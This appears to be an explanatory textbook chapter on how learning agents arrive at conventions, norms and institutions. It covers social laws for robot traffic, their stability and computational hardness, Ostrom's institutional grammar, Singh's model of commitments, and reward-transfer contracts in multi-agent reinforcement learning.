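# How Learning Agents Come to Share Norms and Institutions

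## Conventions, norms and institutions among learning agents

Artificial agents that learn while acting in the same environment can settle into shared patterns of behaviour. Robots in a warehouse may all come to keep to the right, and programs that use the same server may take turns or shut out a program that overuses it. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with many interacting programs, study how such patterns arise, what sustains them and how to write them down as rules. They borrow much of their vocabulary from economics, sociology and law, where the agents are people, and part of the difficulty is deciding when the borrowed words fit artificial agents.

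*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of two robots heading towards each other in a corridor to compare ways of preventing collisions. One programmer could write the software for every robot in the building and plan all their paths together. Roboticists usually did this at the time, but it assumes that one person controls every machine. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Robots would also come and go, and nobody would want to reprogram all of them each time a new one arrived.

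Alternatively, the programmers could program their robots however they like and let the robots resolve each encounter by exchanging messages or appealing to a central traffic controller. This works for two robots, but with a hundred, the controller may get more requests than it can handle, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. So Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a shared rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path. This prevents head-on collisions without a controller or messages, and each programmer gives up only the plans that involve driving on the left. In their view, negotiation is still useful, but robots need it less often.

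In this story, a person thought of the rule. We need a few concepts to properly ask whether learning robots could have arrived at it by themselves.

### Learning, rewards and games

Here, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and changes its behaviour with experience. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its policy so that choices that led to more reward become more frequent. It learns by trying actions rather than being shown the right one, and its eventual behaviour depends heavily on what the designer chose to reward.

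The standard model of several agents learning at the same time is a Markov game. In each state, every agent picks an action, the joint action determines the next state, possibly with some randomness, and each agent receives its own reward. No agent faces a fixed environment because, as Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) pointed out in *On the emergence of social conventions*, while one agent adapts to the agents it has met, those agents are adapting in the same way.

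The simplest Markov game has only one state, so a table of payoffs describes it completely. The table below shows the corridor as such a game, with payoffs from the 1997 paper. In each cell, the first number is the payoff for the robot choosing the row, and the second is the payoff for the robot choosing the column.

| Coordination game | Keep right | Keep left |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep right** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
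| **Keep left** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by switching alone. This game has two: both robots keep right, or both keep left. If one robot moves to the left while the other keeps right, its payoff falls from 1 to −1, so the pattern needs no enforcement once it exists. But the payoffs don't favour right over left, and two learners that start out undecided can keep bumping into each other for a while. A coordination game is any game in which the players do best by matching their choices, whichever choice they match on.

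Now suppose two robots share a charging point. Each can unplug when it has enough for the day's work (cooperate) or stay until its battery is full (defect). The table below uses Shoham and Tennenholtz's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Social dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each robot does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 3 points rather than 1 if the other cooperates, and −2 rather than −3 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although each robot would get three points more if both cooperated. A situation like this, where each agent is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it, is called a social dilemma.

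One way out is a sanction, a penalty or signal of disapproval that agents impose on a rule-breaker. If a defector can expect to lose more than two points, cooperating becomes the better choice in both columns and the dilemma disappears. But the punisher usually loses something too, so agents are again tempted to leave the effort to others, this time the effort of punishing.

### What separates a convention, a norm and an institution

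The two games correspond roughly to a distinction in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses "convention" for a pattern of expectation and behaviour that helps agents coordinate when their interests coincide. When interests partly conflict, social rewards and sanctions may have to reinforce the pattern, and the paper then calls it a norm. Keeping right is a convention, while "Unplug when you have enough" is a norm if the other robots refuse to make way for one that ignores it. That norm would become part of an institution if the group added a robot to manage the queue, a procedure for disputes and some benefit for newcomers who join. An institution is a lasting set of linked norms, roles and incentives through which a group repeatedly achieves goals together.

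The correspondence with the games is only rough, because a norm need not have a dilemma underneath it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a test environment in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden rule, define a norm as a public classing of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can observe. Their norms are arbitrary on purpose; one family prescribes the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag. What makes these norms is the shared standard and the reaction to breaches. The definition also separates what is permitted from what is possible. A wall stops a robot, whereas a norm leaves the forbidden move open and attaches a consequence to it. In their formal model the newcomer's reward at each step is

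R = R<sub>task</sub> − λω,

where R<sub>task</sub> is what it earns from its own task, ω is 1 if it has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Villatoro, in *A Taxonomy of Social Norms*, classes which side of the road to drive on as a "conventional norm". Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) called any rule that leaves each agent a single option a convention, so "always cooperate" in the second table would also count as one. *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) lists habits, rituals and social practices separately, and treats institutions as a different kind of thing from rules. The political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, start instead from institutions, which they define as enduring regularities of human action structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. The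 disagreement is mostly about labels, but it means that two papers on "norm emergence" may be about quite different things.

### Rules designed in advance and rules that emerge

A group can get its rules from an authority or from its own members. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) calls these the top-down and bottom-up routes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds a hybrid in which designers supply some norms at the start and the agents develop them further.

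Designing all the rules beforehand lets the designer check them before anyone relies on them. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave three reasons why this will not always work: the designer may not know the society well enough, the society may change, and finding a good set of rules may take too much computation. As a human parallel, they pointed to software standards, which often spread long before any official body adopts them. Designers can also adopt a rule that began among users. Dafoe and colleagues describe file-sharing networks whose users might at first refuse to share with people who share nothing. Engineers can later build the same rule into the software by slowing service to those who do not contribute.

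Darius and colleagues warn that norms that emerge without being imposed can still be inefficient, unstable or unjust, and that early accidents can fix them in place. If every robot in a population took a needless detour because the others did, that convention would be just as stable as one of taking the direct route.

### Why cooperation needs commitments and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that cooperation calls for: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Commitments are on the list because better information would not make the robots at the charging point cooperate. Even if both know the payoff table and each other's intentions perfectly, each still gains by defecting. Suppose one robot can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other then gets 1 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects,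 so it cooperates. If the first robot instead promised to cooperate unconditionally, the other would defect and get 3.

Agents can seldom bind themselves to conditional commitments on their own, but institutions give them ways to do so. Repeated interaction lets each agent respond in kind to the other's last move, reputation gives agents something to lose by cheating, and a central authority can enforce contracts. Institutions also establish what agents can expect of one another, which matters even when no one is tempted to cheat.

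Lippi, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development*, combined these elements in one compact formulation. They imagine agents that start with little or no knowledge and develop in stages, somewhat as infants do. Each agent has a set of actions A, including doing nothing, and observes a set of variables V, covering its internal state and surroundings. It learns what its actions do, then how to use them to reach a goal, then that other agents are also changing the variables. If the agents can communicate, they learn what messages can accomplish and begin to coordinate. For instance, one robot can ask another for a reading it cannot take itself.

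The institution comes last, and on this account it exists when the agents recognise and adhere to both a set of constraints C(A, V) on how they may perform actions A in conditions V and the commitments and expectations that each communicative act creates for its participants.

In the corridor, V would include a robot's position and whether another robot is approaching. A would include moving, stopping and flashing a light that means "after you". One constraint in C forbids moving along the left side while another robot approaches, and a second might forbid flashing the light where there is no room to pull over. Besides passing on information, flashing the light commits the robot to waiting, so the oncoming robot can plan on it doing so.

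The formulation does not specify what share of the agents must adhere, or how an observer could tell recognition from mere compliance. Lippi and colleagues mention social incentives, but C(A, V) contains no penalty like the one *NormGym* subtracts from the reward. They claim that institutions help complex collective action, not that they are strictly necessary for it. They were also describing a goal, because most builders of multi-agent systems, they wrote in 2021, still designed the institutions explicitly, and the field had no general answer to learners that discover free-riding earns more reward than obeying. Still, "recognise" is a useful requirement, because much of the research on emergence has used a weaker one.

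### Two questions for every study

Is the regularity a norm or only a habit? And which parts of it did the researchers build in?

The usual test for whether a norm has emerged is to count the agents that follow it. According to *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), researchers consider a norm to have emerged when a predetermined percentage of agents follow it. But agents can all behave the same way without sharing a norm. Suppose every robot keeps right because each has separately found that the floor is rougher on the left. The count would be 100 per cent, yet if one robot crossed over, no other would react, and none would have expected it to stay on the right.

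In the simulation described in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), a regularity spreads by simple copying. Each ordinary agent adopts whichever of two states is more common among its neighbours, counting the current step and a few past ones. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no sanctions or explicit rules, and that the same mechanism could describe the spread of opinions or diseases. Influenza can spread through a population without being a norm, so to show a norm, a study needs evidence of how agents respond to a breach, or evidence that they expect others to comply and to think one ought to comply.

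The second question also applies to this simulation. Its code instructs agents to follow the local majority, so their tendency to conform is an assumption of the model. Shymanski and colleagues can discover how fast a new convention takes over, and under which conditions. The norms in *NormGym* are clearly norms, since every breach is publicly sanctioned, but Li and colleagues wrote all fifty of them and scripted the agents that surround the newcomer. Their results are therefore evidence about how an agent learns an existing norm, not about where norms come from.

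*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most studies in separating what the researchers contributed from what the agents contributed. Its agents are large language models that work on separate coding tasks and compete for time on one shared machine. The researchers count a rule as an emergent institution only if the agents devised it and it outlasts the round in which it formed. They supplied an auction, private messages, ballots, a memory and an instruction to base decisions mainly on bids. Among other things, the agents added a rule for breaking ties by ascending task number. One agent proposed it, and another later cited it as established.

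Kumar and colleagues also tested agents without memory, one of their built-in parts. With the model GLM-5.3, agents traded favours in 18 per cent of negotiation rounds when they had memory and in none when they did not. This result is more informative than a list of the agents' parts because it identifies one that the behaviour depends on. The evidence is more mixed on whether trading favours is a norm or a habit. Some agents gave up a better slot to honour an earlier deal, which looks like more than habit, but the researchers had yet to test whether agents punish those who break deals.

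Language models raise a further difficulty because their training text is full of human norms and writing about them. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reported that populations of these models form conventions spontaneously. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objected that the models may recognise the coordination game from their training text and reproduce its known outcome. An experimenter can switch off an agent's memory but cannot easily remove what a model has learned about coordination games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) granted that such contamination can spoil some experiments, but argued that it could not by itself explain the observed dynamics.

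## Rules as restrictions on which actions are allowed

A programmer who wants to prove that "keep to the right" prevents collisions needs a more exact version of the rule. In their 1995 paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz provided one by treating a rule as a restriction on which actions an agent may take in which states. Later formal work on social laws builds on that idea.

### Constraints, legal plans and useful laws

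Shoham and Tennenholtz began with a problem about describing actions. Suppose a car turns left at a junction. Whether it completes the turn depends on the other cars, so a full description of "turn left" would have to list what every other car is doing. A description that ignores the other cars is short but nearly useless, because it predicts only that the car will either turn or crash. Their compromise was to make the predicted outcome depend on the traffic rules in force. If everyone follows the rules, the car completes the turn.

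A constraint is a pair (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is a condition on the agent's state. The constraint forbids a in every state where φ holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. In the corridor, a might be "drive forward" and φ might be "the robot is on the left side of the path".

The function T(s, a, sl) gives the set of states an agent may reach by taking action a in state s under the social law sl. The set can contain several states because the other agents' behaviour is uncertain. A stricter law can remove states from this set but never add any. For example, without a law, a robot driving forward on the right may advance or collide. Under a "keep right" law, the only possible outcome is that it advances.

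A legal plan assigns to every state an action that the law allows there. Doing nothing counts as an action, so a law can forbid stopping. The designer marks some states as focal states, which agents may need to travel between, such as a loading bay and a charging point. A law is useful if an agent always has a legal plan that is certain to get it from any focal state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

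A law must be useful as well as safe. Forbidding all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot would reach its destination. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable, so each agent can better predict the results of its own actions, but it leaves that agent fewer actions to plan with. The designer has to find a law strict enough to make agents predictable but loose enough to let them reach their goals.

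### Two traffic laws for a grid of robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz studied this trade-off for robots on an n-by-n grid, which might represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring point, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point. Robots receive new destinations at unpredictable times.

Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot follows a single fixed circuit, which snakes back and forth down the grid and returns up the right-hand column. The law fixes every move, so the robots have nothing to plan. They all move at the same speed, so the gaps between them never close. Since the circuit passes through every point, a robot on an n by n grid reaches any goal within O(n²) steps, meaning that the worst case grows in proportion to the square of n. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot that has to visit the point directly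 behind it must travel 9,999 steps.

Traffic Law 2 is for robots that can see others one step away. Telling such robots to give way to the right causes deadlocks, so the law is more elaborate. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. A robot can change between rows and columns only a few times before it must turn off into the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it waits long enough for other robots to finish their trips, then heads for the far corner by a path of fixed length. Two robots heading for that corner cannot meet, because the one that entered the block earlier is always closer to it.

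If a robot alone on the grid would need t steps to reach its goal, Traffic Law 2 guarantees that it can get there in t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible on large grids. For a goal n steps away, that is roughly three times as long as it would take alone. The robots spend almost no extra energy on distant goals, since they can switch off while they wait. They also choose their own routes and the order in which they visit destinations.

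These guarantees require that the number of robots grow no faster than the square root of n, so they apply to large, sparsely populated grids. They also depend on how much extra time and energy a robot needs to restart after a stop. If it needs little, the designer can drop the long wait inside the blocks. If a restart takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary move, trips would take only about 1.5 times as long as they would for a robot alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that building robots that can accelerate using little time and energy might be more important than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

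### Why finding a useful law is hard

People designed both traffic laws by hand. A designer might prefer to give a computer a description of the agents and their focal states and have it find a useful law or report that none exists. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would yield fast methods for all of them. Trying every combination of prohibitions soon becomes impractical, because 50 possible prohibitions already give about 10¹⁵ combinations.

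Their proof shows that the difficulty arises because each prohibition changes what other actions accomplish, so a computer cannot choose the prohibitions one at a time. They start from the standard logic puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of statements can satisfy many clauses at once, each of the form "x, or y, or not z". They turn each clause into one step of an agent's journey. The agent can take that step with the action "x" only if the law forbids the action "not x". A law that lets the agent complete the journey therefore also solves the puzzle.

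For some kinds of agent, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. One set of conditions requires that the number of state changes available in each state grow at most logarithmically with the number of states, that the number of focal states be fixed, and that there be a short legal plan between any two focal states that passes through the same states whatever the other agents do. If the designer drops any one of the requirements for few focal states, predictable plans or short plans, the problem is NP-complete again.

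The problem is also tractable if the agent's state splits into a small number of components, such as location, orientation and arm position, with only a few laws affecting each one. This is probably the more natural condition for robots, since a rule about closing windows does not affect a robot's location.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer needs to find a law only once, before the agents start work. Checking a proposed law is a separate task with its own line of research. Researchers have developed checks for systems with numerical constraints and for agents that replan when a step fails, according to *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026), which extends social laws to settings where chance affects the outcome of actions.

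### Choosing among useful laws

Several laws may be useful in the same system. In *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), Fitoussi and Tennenholtz observed that researchers knew this but had no criterion for choosing among these laws. They proposed preferring a minimal law, which is a useful law that stops being useful if the designer removes any of its prohibitions.

Their main example, which they developed in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (2000), is a ring of stations with robots moving between them. If every robot always moves clockwise, none collide and each reaches every station. But this law forbids far more than it needs to. If robots can see two stations in each direction, two prohibitions are enough:

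- A robot may not stay put if another robot is directly behind it.
- A robot may not move backwards unless the two stations behind it are both free.

A robot can still always move forward, because any robot directly in front of it has to move forward too. If the nearest robot is two stations ahead, that robot cannot back into the gap. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that this law is minimal. Its advantage is that a robot that gets a new task may now be able to pause or reverse without anyone rewriting the law.

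However, the looser law depends on working sensors, while "always move clockwise" requires none. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore introduced simplicity as a second criterion. A law is simpler if it requires agents to distinguish fewer kinds of situation. They compare this to a country road where drivers may normally overtake if nothing is coming the other way, but where a complete ban would be safer at night with poor headlamps. No law for the ring is both minimal and simple, but they found one that is both for a version of the robot grid.

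Loosening a law is also computationally hard, since even deciding whether the designer can safely lift one prohibition is NP-hard. A newly permitted action may put other agents in situations they have never had to plan for.

### Laws that agents would accept and laws they would keep

The work described so far assumes that every agent obeys the law. In their 1997 paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz asked when an agent would agree to a law. They defined a social law as a restriction on the actions available in a game, which leaves a smaller sub-game. A law is rational with respect to some measure of the game if the sub-game scores higher on that measure than the original game. They call a law that leaves each agent only one action a convention.

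One such measure is the maximin value, which is the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the corridor game, either side of the path may lead to a collision, so this value is −1. Restricting everyone to the right or everyone to the left raises it to 1, so both conventions are rational.

In the prisoner's dilemma at the charging point, a robot that cooperates may get −3, so the most it can guarantee itself is −2, by defecting. If a law allows both robots only to cooperate, each is guaranteed 1. "Cooperate" is the only convention in this game that is rational by the maximin measure.

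Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since each robot would still gain by defecting alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz avoid this problem by assuming that a law takes effect only if every agent accepts it, and that a central authority then guarantees compliance. "Rational" therefore describes the decision to accept a law and does not imply that an agent would obey it if it were free to break it.

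Other researchers have repeatedly pointed out that this approach assumes agents will obey. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* notes that agents follow social laws because their designers built them to, and that an agent might do better by breaking the law while everyone else obeys. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) calls unconditional obedience a basic assumption of the field and relaxing it an urgent problem. The assumption is reasonable for a fleet with one owner, but less so for the planned Stanford building, where any programmer might have tuned a robot to finish its own errands faster. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a partial remedy in which the designer keeps control of some reliable agents and uses them to remove the other agents' incentive to break the law.

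Another approach is to look for laws that need no enforcement. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) defines a stable law for two agents that judge each option by its worst outcome. The law must guarantee both agents some minimum payoff. If the other agent obeys, no forbidden option may have a better worst outcome than the allowed options. All the options the law allows an agent must also have the same worst outcome, so that the agent has no reason to avoid any of them.

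A law requiring both robots to cooperate fails this test at the charging point, because a robot that defects while the other cooperates is sure to get 3. The only stable law there requires both to defect, and it guarantees each only −2. A stable law can therefore be less beneficial than an unstable one, and some games have no stable law.

Tennenholtz also found that a law can be more stable if it leaves agents some choice. He imagines two investors with four options, A, B, C and D. Both do reasonably well if they stick to A and B. If a convention assigned the first investor to A, the second could exploit this by choosing D, and if it assigned the first to B, the second could choose C. But C does badly against A, and D does badly against B. If the law only forbids C and D, the second investor cannot tell whether the first will choose A or B, so neither forbidden option is safe. This unpredictability,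 which was a drawback of a loose law in the robot grid, deters violations here.

This deterrence depends on the agents being cautious. A reinforcement learner usually tries to maximise its average reward, so it might accept an occasional loss from C if the gains were large enough. Tennenholtz extended the idea to agents that try to minimise regret, but a law that is stable for one kind of agent may not be stable for another.

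### A grammar for strategies, norms and rules

The constraints (a, φ) do not specify what happens to an agent that disobeys. Crawford and Ostrom's "grammar of institutions" includes a penalty as one of the five parts into which it divides statements about behaviour: who the statement applies to; whether it uses "may", "must" or "must not"; what action or outcome it concerns; when and where it applies; and the penalty for disobeying. Ostrom (2005) later revised the grammar, and the examples in the table are hers.

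| Type | Who | May, must or must not | Action or outcome | When and where | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | The person who placed the call | None | Calls back | When the call gets disconnected | None |
| Norm | Microwave users | Must | Clean up their own mess | Always | None |
| Rule | All villagers | Must not | Let animals trample the irrigation channels | Always | The owner pays a fine |

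A shared strategy only describes what people do. Adding "must", "must not" or "may" makes it a norm, and adding a penalty makes the norm a rule. The corridor constraint can be written as "All robots must not drive forward when on the left side of the path". It states no penalty, so by these definitions even a strict social law is a set of norms rather than rules.

Constraints can express obligations as well as prohibitions, because obliging a robot to turn right is the same as forbidding it to do anything else. In the constraint model, an agent may do whatever the law does not forbid, but Ostrom points out that permission amounts to a right only if someone else has a duty to respect it. A robot can be permitted to use the charging point even if no other robot has to make room for it.

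Norms in the grammar can still be costly to break. Ostrom illustrates this with two households that could trade goods, although the second could simply snatch whatever the first brings out. She writes the second household's payoff as

u₂ = π₂ − δ<sub>b</sub>,

where π₂ is what it obtains and δ<sub>b</sub> is the cost of breaking the norm. This cost may be internal, such as guilt, or external, such as the shame of being the subject of gossip. In her example, it has to exceed five units to prevent snatching. If the first household has good reason to believe that it does, it brings out its goods and both end up better off. The equation has the same form as the penalty in *NormGym*, but guilt works without anyone watching.

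The distinction between norms and rules is harder to apply in practice. Schlüter and Theesfeld (2008) count it among the grammar's ambiguities. In *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* (2010), Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues used the grammar to classify provisions in American legislation. One statute required planning organisations to coordinate projects across their boundaries, but they classed this requirement as a norm because it named no penalty. They also relaxed the original scheme's requirement that a further statement provide for enforcement of the penalty. Under that requirement, some provisions they would class as rules could count as norms.

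Among artificial agents, a rule that ends with "or pay a fine" has little force unless a further statement gives some agent the task of collecting the fine. That agent also needs a reason to collect it.

### Blocking an action and punishing it

In the 1995 model, an action that the law forbids in some state has no possible next states, so agents cannot take it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz instead list the physically possible actions in each state separately from those the law prohibits. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) likewise defines a law as a set of banned actions, and treats the game with only lawful actions as the one agents would play if they all obeyed. Ostrom, following the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, holds that prescriptions are about what people are physically able to do.

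If everyone obeys, it does not affect anyone's plans whether a rule makes an action impossible or only penalizes it, but the difference matters a great deal to learning agents. Suppose the charger cuts the power as soon as a robot has enough for the day. The robots then can't defect, so they have nothing to learn about defection. Now suppose robots can stay at the charger, but someone fines each defector 3 points, which is enough to make cooperation the better choice. A robot still has to learn this, perhaps by defecting and being fined.

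Punishment also requires someone to notice the violation and impose the fine, and a robot that values a full battery highly enough will pay the fine and keep charging. But unlike blocking the action, punishment lets a robot break the rule when obeying would be worse, for example when it needs extra charge to reach a person trapped in a lift.

With the automatic cut-off, the designers have built in compliance itself, while with the fine they have built in an incentive that the robots may have learned to respond to. Counting cooperators might not reveal this difference, since the figure could be 100 per cent in both cases. If the robots also decide which behaviour to punish and accept a loss to themselves when they punish it, much more of the norm comes from them.

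### What a designed law leaves open

A proof that a law is useful assumes that the population already follows it. In the corridor, "keep right" and "keep left" are equally useful, and both are rational and stable, so we can't use these properties to predict which one a group of learners will choose, or how many collisions they will have first. The designer also knows every agent's possible states and actions, while a learner may know little more than the rewards it has received.

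Stability helps narrow down the possibilities. Reward-seeking learners are unlikely to keep following a pattern if they can gain by abandoning it, unless something else sustains it. So if learning robots keep cooperating at the charging point, the explanation probably lies outside the payoff table for a single encounter, perhaps in repeated meetings or in penalties.

The hardness results concern a method that has to work for every possible system. A population needs only one workable pattern for its own system, so the results do not show that learners must fail.

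Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their 1995 paper by asking how vulnerable a society would be to agents that break its laws, and whether agents could converge on a law by trial and error. In their 1997 paper, they took up the second question by adding a learning rule, highest cumulative reward, to the definitions of rational laws and conventions.

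## Commitments and contracts between agents

A social law applies to every agent and takes effect before any of them acts. Many arrangements are smaller, such as one agent's commitment to do something once for another in return for something else. Lippi and colleagues made such commitments part of an institution, alongside its constraints. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), the computer scientist Munindar Singh identified the main operations that agents can perform on a commitment, and he has since refined the account.

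### The life of a commitment

In his lecture slides, Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor promises the creditor that if the antecedent becomes true, the consequent will too. Suppose a courier robot offers to bring a workshop robot a spare battery for five credits. The courier is the debtor, the workshop robot is the creditor, the payment is the antecedent and the delivery is the consequent. The table shows what can happen next.

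| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The courier sends the offer | Created |
| The workshop pays five credits | Detached: the courier now owes the battery unconditionally |
| The courier delivers the battery | Discharged |
| The courier takes the money and never delivers | Violated |
| The courier withdraws the offer | Cancelled |
| The workshop lets the courier off | Released |

The courier can also delegate the commitment to another courier, and the workshop can assign it to another robot that needs a battery. Singh's retrospective essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, defines compliance simply as no exchange ending with an agent still owing something on a detached commitment. The courier can therefore withdraw its offer before the workshop pays, but not after.

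Payment and delivery can happen in either order. If the courier delivers first, it has discharged its commitment, but the workshop owes it nothing, because a commitment binds only the party that makes it. The courier therefore needs a second commitment, in which the workshop commits to pay if the battery arrives. Even with both commitments, neither robot is in breach if each waits for the other to go first.

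A designer can impose an obligation on an agent, as with a social law, but an agent becomes the debtor of a commitment only through its own communication.

### What a message means in public

Singh argues that a commitment can exist without a matching intention or belief. Earlier researchers had tried to define messages by the mental states behind them, so that an offer would mean that the sender intends to supply the goods, or that both sides believe it will. In Singh's example, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to keep her from buying one elsewhere, and Alessia may even suspect this. Bianca is still committed, and Alessia can file a complaint if she pays and no camera arrives.

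An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, although it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It is not lying to them, since it may have good evidence that at least 20 won't turn up. If more than 100 turn up, it compensates those it leaves behind.

This matters when different people build the agents, as in the planned Stanford building. Nobody there could inspect every robot's program to find out what it intended, and a learned policy may contain nothing an observer could identify as an intention. But anyone who can see the messages, the payment and the delivery can tell whether the courier kept its commitment.

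The public meaning of a message depends on a convention, however. A shop that quotes a price is offering to sell at that price, but a stockbroker who quotes one to a trader is only reporting the price of the last known trade. An offer between businesses may stand for 30 days, while an airline's fare may stand for a minute. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) developed a logic for two kinds of commitment. A practical commitment is an undertaking to bring something about, like the courier's, and a dialectical commitment is an undertaking to stand by a claim. Agents that share a convention are dialectically committed to the claim that "offer" has a certain meaning. If a designer publishes the list of messages and their meanings, that convention is built in.

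Singh's notation shows when an agent has broken a commitment, but a courier that seeks only reward still needs a reason to deliver. In his account, the organisation in which the agents interact can provide that reason. For instance, an online marketplace such as eBay may penalise a seller that fails to ship the goods.

### Contracts that transfer rewards

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, put the penalty into the agreement itself. In their model, one agent proposes a contract before an ordinary Markov game begins, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the contract changes everyone's rewards while it is in force. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

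A contract θ specifies how much reward changes hands in each state s after each joint action a. Agent i's reward becomes

R′<sub>i</sub>(s, a) = R<sub>i</sub>(s, a) + θ<sub>i</sub>(s, a),

where the transfers θ<sub>i</sub> add up to zero across the agents. A contract can move reward from one agent to another but cannot create any.

Suppose the two robots at the charging point sign a contract under which any robot that defects transfers 3 points to the other. A lone defector's payoff then falls from 3 to 0, and its partner's rises from −3 to 0.

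| With the contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Each robot now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, since it gets 1 rather than 0 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −2 if the other defects. Both have a reason to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get −2 each. Once they sign, both cooperate and neither pays the penalty.

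Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They showed that if the agents can fully observe the game and the set of available contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own choices from any point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

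The argument works backwards from the decision to sign. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than rejecting it. The proposer can keep whatever is left, so it does best when the total payoff is as large as possible. It can secure that total with a "forcing contract", which penalises any departure from the best joint plan heavily enough that every agent follows it.

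Optimal here refers only to the total, which may be divided very unequally. At the charging point, the proposer could add a signing fee of 2.9 points. The other robot would still accept, because −1.9 is better than −2, and the proposer would end up with 3.9. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that contracts can lead to unfair outcomes and suggest that designers limit the transfers, though this may reduce the total.

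The result also depends on having a single proposer. If several agents can propose contracts, one of them may use its own contract to steer the game into a state where it can safely reject the next offer, which improves its bargaining position but can lower total reward. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), gives a weaker result that holds even when agents see only part of the state: richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward.

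The theorem describes equilibria but doesn't establish whether learners will find them. Christoffersen and colleagues tested this with groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size. The harder tests included Harvest, where agents draw on a shared stock, and Cleanup, where they must deal with pollution. Standard learning methods often did badly on these tests, probably because agents take a long time to learn how to act under a given contract. A proposer may therefore give up on a good contract before the others have learned to respond to it.

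To fix this, the researchers trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts before letting them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In almost all the harder tests, these agents earned at least as much in total as agents trained jointly to maximise the group's reward. They also generally earned more than separately trained agents, but in Harvest with two agents, the separately trained ones did about as well. The grid was wide enough for the two agents to keep out of each other's way, so they hardly faced a dilemma.

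Christoffersen and colleagues designed the available contracts by hand for each environment. The agents learned which terms to propose and accept, but they did not work out that overuse was the behaviour to penalise. The researchers proposed learning what a contract should depend on as future work.

### Paying others without an agreement

Agents can also influence one another by giving each other reward without a contract. Lupu and Precup introduced this idea in 2020 and called it gifting. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two variants. In the zero-sum variant, the giver loses as much reward as the recipient gains. In the other, each agent has a fixed gift budget that refills every episode.

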